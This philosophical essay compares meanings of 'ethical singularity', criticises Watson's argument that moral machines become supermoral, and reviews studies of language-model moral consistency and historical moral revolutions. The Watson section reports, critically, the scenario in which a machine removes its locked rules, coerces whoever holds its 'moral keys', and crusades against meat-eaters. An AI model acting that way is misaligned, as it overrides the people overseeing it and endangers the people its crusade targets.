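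Stuart Robinson used the phrase "ethical singularity" for a change in human ethics. His long essay for company directors, bbv consultancy's *If You Are Rethinking Your Ethics*, dates from 2018 or later and is subtitled "The Ethical Singularity Comedy". In one heading, he asks whether pursuing the technological singularity before the ethical one has "put the cart before the horse", but he does not define the ethical singularity. Alan Ettlin repeats the question in *A Synopsis of Stuart Robinson’s Article about Ethics* and does not define the term either. Robinson most likely means a radical transformation of people's basic moral assumptions, which should accompany the technological singularity or, preferably, come before it.

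Robinson thinks such a transformation is necessary because existing moral systems rest on circular reasoning. He imagines a believer who cannot help build lethal drones because he holds that God forbids all killing. An atheist in a democracy may believe that people are entitled to choose their own ethics, and can build the drones as long as he obeys the law. Each is consistent by his own standards, and Robinson considers the two positions virtually impossible to reconcile. He found one such set of moral assumptions in the slogans of the Singularity University, an organisation co-founded by Kurzweil. Speakers at its 2017 summit promised to "make better people", which reminded him of Nietzsche's superhuman.

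Robinson's remedy is "anethicality", an ethically neutral viewpoint outside human ethics. From there, people could ask whether anyone can legitimately impose an ethical system. But a neutral viewpoint offers no standard for judging the new ethics better than the old. Robinson also overstates how firmly people are stuck. He lists homosexuality among the disputes that never end, yet opinion about it has changed greatly in many countries within a generation.

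### How the five senses differ

The answers below follow each writer's description, and a few of them are open to argument.

| Sense | Whose morality changes? | What breaks? | Must it be an improvement? | Does it need superintelligence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runaway machine morality | Machines' | The rate of moral change, then prediction | Yes | No |
| Ethical event horizon | Possibly nobody's | Understanding, and often prediction | No | Yes, if the gap is to be vast |
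| Conscious machines | Nobody's | The level: new beings deserve consideration | No | No |
| Transformed human ethics | Humans' | The level: new assumptions replace old ones | That is the hope, but the standard is unclear | No |
| Machines as moral guides | Machines', then humans' | The rate of human moral progress | Yes | Not strictly |

The last answer in the last row is "not strictly" because only some of the advantages Hall lists depend on greater intelligence. A machine with ordinary human intelligence could still let others inspect its program or remember a thousand years of experience. But Hall thought deeper understanding mattered most, and a machine that understood no more than the people it guided would have less to teach them.

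### Four test cases

Suppose that voters decide farming animals is wrong, and the government closes a tenth of the animal farms each year until none are left after ten years. This is a moral revolution. As described, it counts as a singularity only in Robinson's sense, and only if the voters have changed their basic assumptions. If they have just applied to pigs a rule against cruelty that they already applied to dogs, their ethics has not changed much. The case would also fit Hall's account if machines had taught the voters to see their mistake.

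The case does not fit the other three senses. No machine has improved its morals, and everyone can follow the arguments. No new moral patients have appeared either, because the pigs were already conscious before voters began to take that seriously. Forecasters can also use the government's timetable to calculate how many farms will remain each year.

**A machine's decisions are right but unintelligible.** Suppose a machine decides which patients should receive scarce organs and is always right, but no doctor can understand its reasons. This is an ethical event horizon if the reasons are too deep for a human mind, but not if doctors would find them simple once someone had extracted them from a calculation involving billions of numbers. Kaweske's looser definition might cover both cases.

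The machine is supermoral if its verdicts reflect a better morality, but Watson's singularity also requires a runaway process, which a machine with fixed rules would not undergo. It would serve poorly as the kind of guide Hall wanted, because doctors could obey it without learning anything. They would also have trouble confirming that it was right. They could count how many patients survived, but they could not determine from that count whether a young parent should come before an older patient who had waited longer. Hulme's sense would apply only if the machine was conscious, and Robinson's only if human ethics changed as well.

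If a machine became conscious while ethics stayed the same, only Hulme's definition would count it as a singularity, even if nobody noticed. If a company were running a million copies of the program, a million new moral patients might appear overnight, which would be a huge jump in level.

People might not need a new ethics to respond well. Someone who already believed that suffering matters, whoever suffers, would only need to learn that the machines could suffer. If people knew this and carried on as before, they would be failing morally, but the ethical singularity would still consist in the machines' consciousness, not in how people treated them.

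**Morality collapses rapidly.** Suppose a democracy brings back torture and slavery within five years. This is not a moral singularity in Watson's or Hall's sense, because both require improvement. It is not an ethical event horizon either, because human cruelty is easy to understand. A machine whose reasoning became both evil and incomprehensible, however, would be past that horizon. Hulme's definition does not apply because no machine has become conscious.

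The technological singularity does not have to be good, since Vinge named human extinction as one of its possible results. A moral singularity modelled on it would have to include collapses that were fast or strange enough, which rules out any definition that requires improvement. Only Robinson's sense could fit. He plainly hoped for something better, but a collapse can transform a society's moral assumptions as thoroughly as a reform can, and from his neutral viewpoint he has no grounds for telling them apart.

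### Close parallels and borrowed words

Despite that difference, Watson's sense comes closest to the technological singularity. It has a feedback loop like the one in Good's intelligence explosion, with moral rules in place of machine designs, and it leads to conduct that people cannot foresee or direct. The main gap is that her machines may not need superhuman intelligence, which Vinge considered essential.

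Fly's ethical event horizon closely parallels Vinge's limit on human understanding, and it has the same cause, a mind far more intelligent than any human. But it does not depend on acceleration, since people would face the same horizon if superintelligence arrived after five centuries of slow, steady work.

Hall's version still has more intelligent machines, but without most of the break. As long as the machines can explain their morals well enough to teach them, people can still understand what is happening and have some say in it. Moral progress would be faster, perhaps much faster, but of a kind people already know.

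Hulme and Robinson mostly borrow the word "singularity" rather than the technological concept. Hulme's conscious machine might be no more intelligent than a mouse. Robinson thought the transformation he wanted should come before superintelligence, in which case superintelligence could not trigger it.

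## The argument that moral machines would become more moral than people

Watson expects machines to become supermoral because she thinks that, unlike people, they cannot live with contradictions. She made the argument in her 2015 post and repeated much of it in her 2019 article. Its premises are roughly as follows.

1. People give a machine the ordinary morality of a Western society.
2. The machine finds contradictions in this morality.
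3. It removes them by changing some of its moral premises.
4. These changes lead it, round after round, towards a more objective morality.
5. When it finds a better morality that it can validate by logic, it must adopt it, since refusing would mean choosing evil.
6. It must also bring others to adopt the better morality, so that they stop doing evil too.
7. Any machine with a morality will therefore become supermoral, so all machines will be either amoral or supermoral.

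According to Watson, a machine whose makers had locked its moral rules would have to remove the lock or shut itself down. Shutting down would stop only that machine from doing wrong, so she expected it to force whoever held its "moral keys" to let it upgrade. The first supermoral machine would then enlighten the others in a rapid cascade.

### Why she fears moral machines more than amoral ones

Watson compares an amoral machine to a sociopath, who usually works alone and wants only the quickest solution to his own problems. She thinks societies' ways of catching such people work reasonably well after the fact. Machines with strong moral convictions would be harder to detect, because people could not predict what a better morality would demand. They would also have a reason to join forces, and she imagines a "legion" of them going on a crusade to build their ideal world.

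Watson's examples show how far the machines might go. If taxation is theft, armed revolt might be a reasonable response. If animals have the same rights as human infants, nearly everyone who eats meat is paying for murder. The machines could act against meat-eaters without thinking them guilty, just as the police may restrain a sleepwalker who is holding a knife but means no harm. Watson expected some people to side with the machines, and she feared civil wars worse than those of the Reformation. The result might be a peaceful utopia, but many humans, animals and machines could die first.

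One of the four reviewers of Watson's article asked her to better justify ranking supermoral machines as the greater problem. The comparison with sociopaths is poor because amoral agents cooperate when it benefits them, as criminal gangs do. A thousand copies of one program might also all pursue the same goal without caring about right and wrong.

Her fear is also hard to reconcile with her claim that the machines' morality would be objectively better. If it were better, a crusade it required would be justified, and people horrified by the crusade would be judging it by a worse standard. A better morality might instead give great weight to the deaths in a civil war and forbid the crusade. Her scenario is more plausible, and just as frightening, if the machines are certain of their morality but wrong about it, and that danger does not depend on machines getting closer to moral truth.

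### Three ways to repair a contradiction

Watson names three inconsistencies in Western morality: moral relativism, rules that do not apply to everyone, and the initiation of violence. None of them is clearly a contradiction. A law that forbids assault can consistently make an exception for police who arrest suspects by force. A parent who feeds her own children first contradicts herself only if she also believes she owes every child the same.

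Two duties can also clash without contradicting each other. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, describes a precise test for such clashes. A language model extracted moral dilemmas from four classic works of literature and rewrote each as a description of the situation plus two duties. A logic program then checked whether a person in that situation could fulfil either duty but not both. Of 185 candidates, 156 passed. Suppose a doctor has promised to attend her daughter's wedding, and a stranger collapses in front of her on the way. On most days she can keep her promises and help people in danger. Today she can put the stranger first without concluding that promises don't matter.

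Ordinary morality probably does contain some real contradictions, so Watson's machine would have something to repair. But a contradiction shows only that at least one of the claims involved is false. It doesn't show which one. Her own example of animals and infants can be turned into three claims that many people would accept:

- **A.** It is wrong to kill a human baby for food.
- **B.** If it is wrong to kill one creature for food, it is also wrong to kill any other whose mind is at least as developed.
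- **C.** It is permissible to kill a pig for food.

If a pig's mind is at least as developed as a newborn baby's, any two of the claims are compatible, but the three cannot all be true. The machine can restore consistency by dropping any one of them.

| Claim dropped | What the machine then believes |
|---|---|
| C | Killing pigs for food is wrong, so billions of people take part in a serious wrong |
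| B | Something besides the mind matters, such as being human, and people may go on eating pork |
| A | Killing babies for food is permissible |

Dropping C could produce the crusader Watson fears. Dropping B leaves the machine with much the same morality as most people, and dropping A makes it a monster. All three results are equally consistent, so logic alone gives the machine no reason to prefer one.

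A sensible machine would keep the claims that it had most reason to believe. Nearly everyone is surer of A than of B or C, so the machine would probably keep A. Philosophers often reason this way, adjusting their principles to fit their judgements about cases, and their judgements to fit their principles, until the two agree. They call the result "reflective equilibrium". But this procedure uses human moral judgements as evidence, which ties the machine to what people already think. Watson needs some other guide that would lead the machine away from human opinion and towards the truth, and she does not supply one.

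Her argument also lacks the feedback that a runaway requires. If a morality contains ten separate contradictions like the one about pigs, each with three possible repairs, the machine could end up with any of 3¹⁰, or 59,049, consistent moralities, and two machines with the same starting rules could choose different ones. After ten repairs, either machine would have nothing left to fix. The process could run away only if each repair exposed, on average, more than one new contradiction. Good's intelligence explosion could continue because a machine that is better at design can design a better successor, whereas a machine that has made its beliefs more consistent has not necessarily become better at ethics.

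### Would a machine have to adopt a better morality?

In 2015 Watson wrote that a machine would have to adopt any superior morality that could be "logically proven". In 2019 she changed this to a morality that the machine could logically validate. Logic alone cannot establish a morality in either sense, because it can only derive conclusions from premises. A proof that eating meat is wrong needs at least one moral premise, such as the claim that causing needless pain is wrong, and a machine can avoid the conclusion by rejecting that premise.

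The word "must" is ambiguous too. It could mean that the machine *ought* to adopt the better morality or that it *will*, and Watson's prediction requires the second. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) gave a reason to expect that it will not. An agent chooses between options by the goals it has at the time, so if its top goal is X, it will not rationally turn itself into an agent that wants Y when this would make X less likely. Bostrom gives the example that someone trying to become a person who wanted to hurt you would not be much of a friend. On this view, a machine that began with one morality would normally try to keep it.

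*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) notes some exceptions. An agent might change its final goals to win other agents' trust, or to free the resources used to store a goal that hardly ever matters. It might also have a goal about its own goals, such as becoming more compassionate.

This last exception suggests a better version of Watson's premise. Suppose one machine wants to tell the truth, keep its promises and prevent pain. If it came across an argument that promises do not matter, it would have no reason to stop caring about them, and might have some reason to avoid thinking about the argument. A second machine wants only to do whatever is right. It keeps promises because that is its best guess about what is right, and if it found a better guess, it would stop without changing its final goal.

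Watson's premise is nearly true by definition for a machine that wants to do whatever is right, but false for one that values promises for their own sake. Her claim that *any* attempt to engineer machine morality will lead to a supermoral singularity is therefore too strong, because much depends on which kind of machine people build.

### Crusades and fixed rules

Even if a machine found a better morality, it is doubtful that it would have a duty to convert others. That morality might require it to let people live by their own judgement. The machine would also have good reason to doubt its latest discovery. If it had revised its morality fifty times, believing each version when it adopted it, it would have to accept that it had been wrong fifty times and could be wrong again. It would therefore have little justification for starting a war over its current view.

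Watson's conclusion also rules out a machine that is about as moral as people are. Her first reviewer questioned this, suggesting that builders might hold a machine at that level with fixed rules that it could not override, and asked her to explain why that was impossible. Watson replied in the journal's review record that she had worked the comments into her revision. In the published article, she still claims that a human level of morality is unsustainable in machines. In two sentences that were not in the 2015 post, she adds that human decisions and regulations tend to favour ethical limits and the greater good, and that people will therefore probably program machines to follow the best moral interpretation of each situation.

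This guess about what programmers will want does not answer the reviewer, who asked whether fixed rules would work. Programmers who tried to write down the best interpretation would also have to rely on their own human understanding of ethics.

Elsewhere in the article, Watson partly answers this by saying that the machine would find a way to remove whatever blocked its moral growth. But it would try only if it gave the better morality priority over the rule, and it would succeed only if it had the power. Vinge's point about competition is a stronger reason to doubt that fixed rules would last, since people might abandon any that held their machines back, but machines without rules would not necessarily have better morals.

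Watson's article contains a counterexample to its own conclusion. Watson warns that a machine that learned without supervision might learn the wrong things and become immoral, and an immoral machine would be neither amoral nor supermoral.

### From intelligence to goodness

A machine that wants to do what is right still has to find out what that is. Watson thought a machine might do this without general intelligence, but optimists more commonly argue that superintelligent machines would understand ethics better than people do. They have to show both that more intelligence brings moral insight and that moral insight brings the motivation to act on it.

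Chalmers discussed this possibility in his 2010 paper, where he used the word "supermoral" five years before Watson's post. He contrasted the views of two eighteenth-century philosophers, David Hume and Immanuel Kant. Hume thought that values are independent of reason, so a being could want anything, however intelligent and rational it was. Kant thought that some values are more rational than others and that a fully rational being would also be fully moral. If Kant was right, and if rationality rises with intelligence, an intelligence explosion would also bring a "morality explosion", and the resulting machines would presumably be benign.

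Chalmers saw several ways this could fail. Kant might have built morality into his idea of rationality, in which case a machine could be extremely intelligent without being rational in his sense. Intelligence could also influence a machine's values without making them morally better. Chalmers leaned towards Hume, though he was not certain, and he thought that some AI systems might not have goals clearly separate from their reasoning. He also noted that if Kant was right, people would find it harder to control machines by giving them lasting values, because a more intelligent machine might reject its predecessors' values as irrational.

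Hume's position is easy to exaggerate. Oxford University Press' *What might superintelligences value?* (2015), a blog post about the same dispute, contrasts Hume and Kant so sharply that one reader objected that someone who wants gin will no longer want to drink from a glass after learning that it holds petrol. New facts clearly change what people want. But that person would still want gin, and a Humean can say that they have changed their mind only about how to get it.

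Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which is close to Hume's view, holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends, and a machine could use these skills to cure diseases or to count grains of sand. He borrowed the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care about pain on any future Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over the slightest discomfort on Wednesday. Parfit considered this irrational, but Bostrom argued that the man could still be brilliant at planning.

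The thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong and believing an act to be wrong always gives some motive to avoid it. Bostrom replies that a machine might have a stronger desire that overrides this motive, or might become extremely intelligent without forming such beliefs. A third possibility is a machine so alien that it has nothing like human beliefs and desires. *arguing orthogonality published form*, a post on the forum LessWrong, presents a paper that defends a narrower version of the thesis. The paper argues that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could exist, and that people who can build human-level AI can give it an extremely broad range of goals. The same would hold for any superintelligence that people built, directly or through other machines.

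The orthogonality thesis is a claim about what is possible, so it counts against the claim that a superintelligence *must* be good but leaves open how likely a good one is. Training on human writing might make decent goals common, or it might only make machines good at describing decency.

Bostrom was more hopeful about moral knowledge in his 2003 paper. "To the extent that ethics is a cognitive pursuit," he wrote, a superintelligence could do it better than human thinkers. If reasoning and evidence can answer moral questions, a better reasoner should answer more of them correctly. People might ask the superintelligence how they would judge an outcome if they had thought about it for a very long time, with better memories and more intelligence. This is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, because a machine could know a great deal about ethics and not care, just as a con artist can know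 how his victim will feel. Bostrom also stressed that the designers would have to choose the machine's original motives.

In *Godseed*, Özkural (2014) thought it premature to assume that more intelligence could not improve a machine's ethical knowledge. He argued that intelligent agents understand the world, including ethics, better and so form better goals and plans. He also noted that heavy industrial robots have killed people and that more intelligent robots could avoid such accidents.

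Özkural's example of robots that learn not to crush workers supports part of his claim, because many moral errors come from ignorance of the facts. Doctors who bled their patients usually meant to help them, and better medical knowledge was enough to correct their mistake. But the robots must already aim not to hurt workers. Intelligence helps them achieve that aim, and Özkural gives no example in which intelligence corrects a bad final goal.

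*the domain of orthogonality*, another forum post, tries to close this gap. It assumes that there are moral truths and that anyone who grasps them is moved to act on them. A machine whose plan affects people would have to predict their reactions. Human behaviour depends partly on moral truths, so the machine would have to learn these truths, and would then be moved to give up any plan that harmed people. The author admits that knowing moral truths only implicitly might not motivate a machine, and that a sufficiently powerful machine might not care how people reacted.

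A simpler objection is that the machine only needs to know what people *believe* is right. An atheist can predict when her Muslim neighbours will fast without believing that God requires it. A machine could likewise predict that people would resist being turned into paperclips because they think it is wrong, without judging whether they are right.

A machine that discovered moral truths might still not be kind to people. Oxford University Press' post describes a scenario in which superintelligences try to understand the universe and find some cosmic purpose in it. They might embrace this purpose and conclude that human beings are irrelevant to it. Machines designed to be friendly could then reluctantly set people aside.

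### Moral truth and motivation

What to expect of an intelligent machine depends largely on two philosophical disputes, over whether moral realism is true and whether moral judgement motivates by itself, as "motivational internalists" believe. Critics of internalism often describe someone who sincerely judges that she ought to help a friend but is too depressed to have any inclination to do it. Internalists can reply that she doesn't really make the judgement, or that her illness blocks a motive she would otherwise have.

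| | Moral judgement motivates by itself | Moral judgement needs a separate desire |
|---|---|---|
| **Moral realism is true** | A machine that discovers moral truths has some motive to act on them | A machine may know what is right and ignore it |
| **Moral realism is false** | A machine has some motive to act on its moral judgements, but there is no independent truth for them to approach | A machine acts on whatever goals its design and training gave it |

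Watson's prediction is most plausible if realism and internalism are both true. Even then, machines would have to be able to discover moral truths, and the resulting motive would have to be stronger than their other goals. If realism is true and internalism is false, builders could still make her prediction come true by giving machines a desire to do whatever is right. If realism is false, her prediction cannot come true as she stated it. Philosophers have not settled whether realism or internalism is true, so nobody has good grounds for much confidence about whether intelligence will make machines good.

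### What language models' moral judgements show

Language models learn from human writing, so they start with something like the ordinary morality in Watson's first premise, but they also give contradictory answers. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) asked three open models moral questions from the standpoint of a single ethical school (utilitarianism, virtue ethics, or deontology, which judges acts by rules). Each model answered three versions of every question. The researchers translated the answers into formal logic, with help from AI agents and human annotators, and checked each pair for contradictions.

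The share of contradictory pairs ranged from almost none to 78 per cent, depending on the school and the scenario. But all three models were small by the standards of 2026. The largest had 20 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. The versions of a question also raised slightly different moral tensions, so some of the contradictions may have been reasonable responses to different cases.

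van Nuenen (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, used larger models from 2024 and 2025 and collected 129,156 judgements on everyday dilemmas. Superficial changes of wording reversed 7.5 per cent of the verdicts. That figure means little, because the models disagreed with themselves 4 to 13 per cent of the time when they simply got the same question again. Telling the story from another point of view, with the content unchanged, reversed 24.3 per cent. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance (2026)* reports a related weakness: for many models, the position taken on a dilemma changes when the question swaps a positive wording for a negative one with the same content.

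These results count against Watson's claim that a morality as inconsistent as people's is unsustainable in a machine. Language models have such a morality, yet developers have sold them to millions of people. She could answer that the models in these tests were not free to rewrite themselves.

### A model that judged its own arguments

*Consistency Is Not Validity* comes closer to testing Watson's loop, because it trained a model on the model's own judgements of moral arguments. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues combined their 156 literary dilemmas with five ethical theories to make 780 training prompts. A small version of Google's Gemma 4 model wrote eight answers to each prompt. The same model then compared all 28 pairs of answers, reading each pair in both orders, and training rewarded the arguments it judged better. Because the judge and the writer were the same model, every round of training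 changed both.

The model was more consistent after training. Swapping the order of the options had reversed its verdict on 14.3 per cent of highly ambiguous dilemmas, and this fell to 6.6 per cent. Its replies also sounded more confident. Words such as "must" and "should" became much more common, and the share of vague, indirect replies to people asking for advice fell from 25.5 to 6.2 per cent.

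Its judgement did not improve. When the researchers gave it both sides of a personal conflict, it sided with the person telling the story 44.0 per cent of the time, compared with 45.3 per cent before. It accepted a user's slanted description of a problem slightly more often. Its accuracy at choosing a fable's moral from five options fell from 56.5 to 53.4 per cent.

For a loop like Watson's to keep improving, the judge would have to get better too. The trained model agreed with human ratings of arguments no more often than the original had, and it failed to reach a stable verdict on 47.3 per cent of pairs, up from 33.5 per cent. Greater consistency was also easy to achieve without training. When the researchers put four well-chosen examples in its instructions, the untrained model reversed its verdict in only 2.1 per cent of cases, but it then accepted users' slanted descriptions far more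 often.

The experiment used one small model and two passes through the training data, so it cannot show that a larger system would fail in the same way. The training also rewarded good arguments, which can be made for either side of a question. But the experiment does show that a system can remove inconsistencies by its own standards without getting any closer to good judgement, whereas Watson assumes that removing them improves judgement.

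### Agreement, obedience and insight

The tests have a more basic limitation, which is that their right answers usually come from people. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models (2026)*, early research treated machine morality as predicting human judgements. One system, Delphi, learned from 1.75 million such judgements, mostly made by educated crowd workers in the United States. Doing well on a test of this kind would show that a model knew what those people thought.

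A model that condemned slavery would have failed a similar test built from the opinions of slave-owners in 1750. Today, a supermoral machine would likewise lose marks on every question that it got right and people got wrong, so it might score no better than a machine making ordinary mistakes. Tests of consistency avoid this problem because they need no answer key, but a consistent defender of slavery would pass them.

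Developers can also test whether models that act on their own stay within the limits people set. Such tests give evidence about conduct, which answers to written dilemmas cannot provide, but they measure obedience. A model could pass by carrying out a cruel instruction to the letter, and it could fail by exceeding a limit for good or bad reasons. Watson predicted that a supermoral machine would break through the limits people set for it, but a machine that had misunderstood its instructions or aimed only to finish a task would also do so. To tell these machines apart, researchers would need to find out why the model had exceeded its authority and use their own moral judgement to decide whether the reason was good.

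## Whether moral progress has come in jumps

Three centuries ago, most Europeans accepted slavery, duelling and judicial torture. Few of their descendants do. Philosophers and historians disagree about whether such changes happened steadily or in bursts. If they happened in bursts, a future moral leap would be easier to believe because it would have precedents.

### Steady pressure towards improvement

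The philosopher Peter Singer gave the best-known account of gradual moral progress in *The Expanding Circle* (1981). He argued that people first cared only about their family and tribe, and later about their nation, all human beings and finally animals. He thought that sympathy first came from evolution and that reasoning then widened it. Someone who defends her conduct to strangers has to offer reasons they could accept too. Once she grants that her own interests count for no more than her neighbour's, she will struggle to explain why a foreigner's should count for less. Each step makes the next one easier to see, but nothing in the argument determines how long a step should take.

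In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker described a tenfold to fiftyfold fall in European homicide rates since the late Middle Ages. He gave much of the credit to governments that suppressed private revenge and to trade, which made other people more valuable alive than dead. He also credited the growing influence of women, wider contact with other people's lives, and reasoning of the kind Singer describes. Even a fiftyfold fall over five centuries averages less than 1 per cent a year. But Pinker thought some changes came faster, and he called the campaigns against torture and slavery a "Humanitarian Revolution".

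Sauer thinks that several mechanisms push societies towards improvement, although history has no final goal and improvement is not guaranteed. As a society grows, its members need fair terms for dealing with strangers. They also encounter more ways of life and notice that many of their own rules are optional. Pointless rules tend to disappear because few people try to preserve them and each generation copies the last imperfectly. People can also move to places that treat them better, or copy those places' laws. Sauer's example is Magdeburg, a medieval German city whose law no longer punished a father for a murder his son committed. More than eighty other cities copied its charter and institutions.

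Moving away only helps people who are free to leave. Enslaved Africans in Jamaica could not choose a kinder society. The growth of trade, which Pinker counts as a civilising force, had helped create the plantations where they worked.

Sauer does not expect moral progress to look smooth. He concedes that there was little or no such progress for most of human history. He finds it conceivable that moral progress follows a series of S-curves, like those Kurzweil drew for technology, with each burst of change followed by a slowdown. A society that reaches the top of one curve may start another or decline.

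### Revolutions in honour and in ideas

In *The Honor Code* (2010), the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah studied three practices that lasted for centuries and ended within decades: duelling among British gentlemen, foot-binding in China and slavery in the British Empire. He calls such changes moral revolutions, which he described to Big Think as "big changes in moral life over a relatively short period". In his view, new arguments did not cause these revolutions. As The New York Review of Books summarised his case, moral arguments had long condemned all three practices without changing what people did.

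Appiah credits honour with ending these practices, and defines it as an entitlement to respect under some code. A gentleman who refused a duel lost the respect of other gentlemen. But once shopkeepers began to fight duels and newspapers to mock them, a duel no longer proved that a man was a gentleman. According to *Review of THE HONOR CODE*, notions of honour had sustained each practice for centuries before ending it.

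Foot-binding collapsed especially fast. Chinese reformers came to see it as a national humiliation, and families joined societies whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. In Tinghsien, a rural district south of Beijing, the share of girls with bound feet fell from 99 per cent in 1889 to 94 per cent in 1899 and almost zero in 1919, according to figures cited by the political scientist Gerry Mackie.

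According to Harvey's *Analysing honour* (2011), Appiah holds that practices end only when they come into conflict with honour. This may overstate the role of honour, because the Chinese societies against foot-binding also solved a practical problem. A family that stopped binding its daughter's feet on its own might leave her without a husband, but families that stopped together could marry their children to one another.

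The philosopher Robert Baker puts more weight on ideas. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2020) describes the main innovation of his book *The Structure of Moral Revolutions* (2019) as applying Thomas Kuhn's theory of scientific revolutions to morality. Kuhn thought that scientists normally work within a shared framework, or "paradigm", and replace it after it fails to explain some anomaly. In Baker's version, moral dissidents notice conduct that the accepted morality does not handle well and set out to replace its framework. McCullough's review, also titled *The Structure of Moral Revolutions*, lists the steps that follow: the dissidents spread their ideas, rules and laws absorb them, society accepts them, and people abandon the old moral vocabulary.

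Baker distinguishes moral revolution from reform, in which dissidents change how people apply a moral framework but keep the framework itself. He also distinguishes it from drift, in which outside forces change morality without anyone intending it. He classes gay rights as a revolution, the American campaign against duelling as a reform, and the fading stigma of illegitimate birth as drift. Appiah treats the end of duelling in Britain as a revolution, so the number of moral revolutions depends partly on whose classification is used.

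Baker's revolutions need not be quick either. In *Recent Work on Moral Revolutions*, Klenk, O'Neill and colleagues (2022) found that Appiah associates revolutions with speed, while Baker allows many generations to pass between a dissident's idea and a change in how the community behaves. They suggested that both could be right if a revolution develops slowly but behaviour changes suddenly. This can be checked in two cases by following argument, opinion, law and conduct separately.

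### British abolition, 1787 to 1838

The moral argument against slavery was at least a century old by the time Parliament responded to it. Quakers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, protested against slavery in 1688, and London Quakers decided in 1761 to expel members who traded in slaves. In May 1787 twelve men, nine of them Quakers, formed a committee in London to campaign against the slave trade. They added a great deal of evidence about conditions on the ships but kept the same basic moral argument.

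Organised opposition to the slave trade did jump between 1788 and 1792. Nobody took polls, so petitions are the best guide. Parliament received about a hundred in 1788 and 519 in 1792. The 1792 petitions carried some 390,000 signatures, perhaps one for every eight adult men in Britain. Some of this jump reflects how well the abolition committee organised, since people who already disliked the trade could not sign until someone brought them a petition. According to *Making Change*, a chapter on honour and social movements, people from many classes were ashamed of the trade and came to share an identity as abolitionists.

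But the House of Commons rejected abolition of the slave trade by 163 votes to 88 in 1791. A year later it voted by 230 to 85 to end the trade gradually, but the House of Lords delayed the measure until it lapsed. War with revolutionary France then made popular campaigns look dangerous, and the movement went quiet. Parliament did not ban the trade until 1807, after the Commons had backed the bill by 283 votes to 16.

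Shame can explain why so many people signed petitions against the slave trade in 1792, but not why Parliament took until 1807 to abolish it. A new government came to power in 1806 and that year stopped British traders from supplying enslaved people to foreign colonies, partly as a war measure. This ended much of the trade before the 1807 vote.

Slavery itself remained legal in the colonies for another generation. In 1831 tens of thousands of enslaved people rose up in Jamaica, and in 1832 a reform of Parliament weakened the planters' allies there. More than 5,000 petitions against slavery followed in 1833, with about 1.3 million signatures. Parliament passed an act that year freeing some 800,000 people from August 1834. The act paid their owners £20 million in compensation, about 40 per cent of a year's government spending, and paid the freed people nothing. Most of them had to go on working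 for their former owners as "apprentices", largely without pay, until 1838.

Conduct changed most abruptly in the British slave trade. British ships were carrying roughly 40,000 Africans across the Atlantic each year just before the 1807 ban, and almost none soon afterwards. But ships from other countries continued the trade for another half-century, and about a quarter of all the Africans shipped across the Atlantic were taken after 1807.

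### Same-sex marriage in America

The argument for same-sex marriage was also familiar before the law changed. Two men in Minnesota went to court over a marriage licence in 1970, and the Supreme Court dismissed their appeal in 1972. When Gallup asked supporters for their reasons in 2012, about a third mentioned equal rights and another third mentioned love or personal choice, none of which was a new idea.

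Opinion is much easier to follow in this case. Gallup began asking in 1996 whether the law should recognise same-sex marriages. The latest figures in the table come from Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026). All figures are percentages of American adults, and a dash means there is no figure.

| Year | Favour legal same-sex marriage | Think most Americans favour it | Know someone who has told them they are gay |
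|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 27 | – | – |
| 2004 | 42 | – | 58 |
| 2009 | 40 | – | 58 |
| 2013 | 53 | 30 | 75 |
| 2015 | 60 | 42 | – |
| 2020 | 67 | 48 | – |
| 2022 | 71 | – | – |
| 2026 | 65 | – | – |

Whether there was a lasting acceleration in support depends on where one divides the series. If one divides it at 2009, a low point, support rose by an average of 1 point a year from 1996 to 2009 and 2.4 points a year from 2009 to 2022. If one divides it at 2007, when support stood at 46 per cent, the average rise is 1.7 points a year in both periods.

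Support for same-sex marriage rose most between one May poll and the next in 2011, when it went from 44 to 53 per cent, but a poll that December found only 48 per cent. Earlier questions in a poll could matter just as much. In May 2004, 42 per cent supported same-sex marriage when Gallup raised it after asking about gay rights and the legality of gay relationships. In July, without those earlier questions, 32 per cent did, a ten-point difference that equals about six years of the long-term trend.

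The law changed much faster than public opinion. Massachusetts became the first state to allow same-sex marriage in 2004, and only nine states allowed it at the start of 2013. Courts then struck down one ban after another, and on 26 June 2015 the Supreme Court required every state to allow it. Public support was 60 per cent in May 2015 and 58 per cent in July.

An earlier ruling may have set opinion back. In early May 2003, 60 per cent of Americans thought gay relations between consenting adults should be legal. In June the Supreme Court struck down the remaining state laws against them, and by late July the figure had fallen to 48 per cent. Support took about four years to recover.

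Conduct that depended on the law changed when the law did. A same-sex couple in Texas could not marry there until the day of the 2015 ruling. Other conduct, such as telling people that one is gay, changed less evenly. In 1985, 24 per cent of Americans said that a friend, relative or coworker had come out to them as gay. The share reached 56 per cent in 2003, barely moved for six years and then rose to 75 per cent by 2013. The later rise resembles a burst, but it is hard to date because there were so few polls.

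These cases only partly fit the suggestion by Klenk and colleagues that moral revolutions develop slowly but change behaviour suddenly. In both countries, the law changed suddenly, and so did the conduct it directly controlled. But organised opinion in Britain surged fifteen years before Parliament banned the trade, while American opinion rose steadily without a jump.

### How gradual causes produce a sudden shift

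Laws change in jumps partly because they have to pass by a vote. If support in a legislature rises by one seat a year, the law stays the same until supporters gain a majority. A crowd can behave similarly without voting.

In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter imagined 100 people deciding whether to join a riot. Each has a threshold, which is the number of others who must riot before that person will. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with a threshold of 0 starts, the person with a threshold of 1 joins, then the person with a threshold of 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would riot alone, even though the rest of the crowd is the same.

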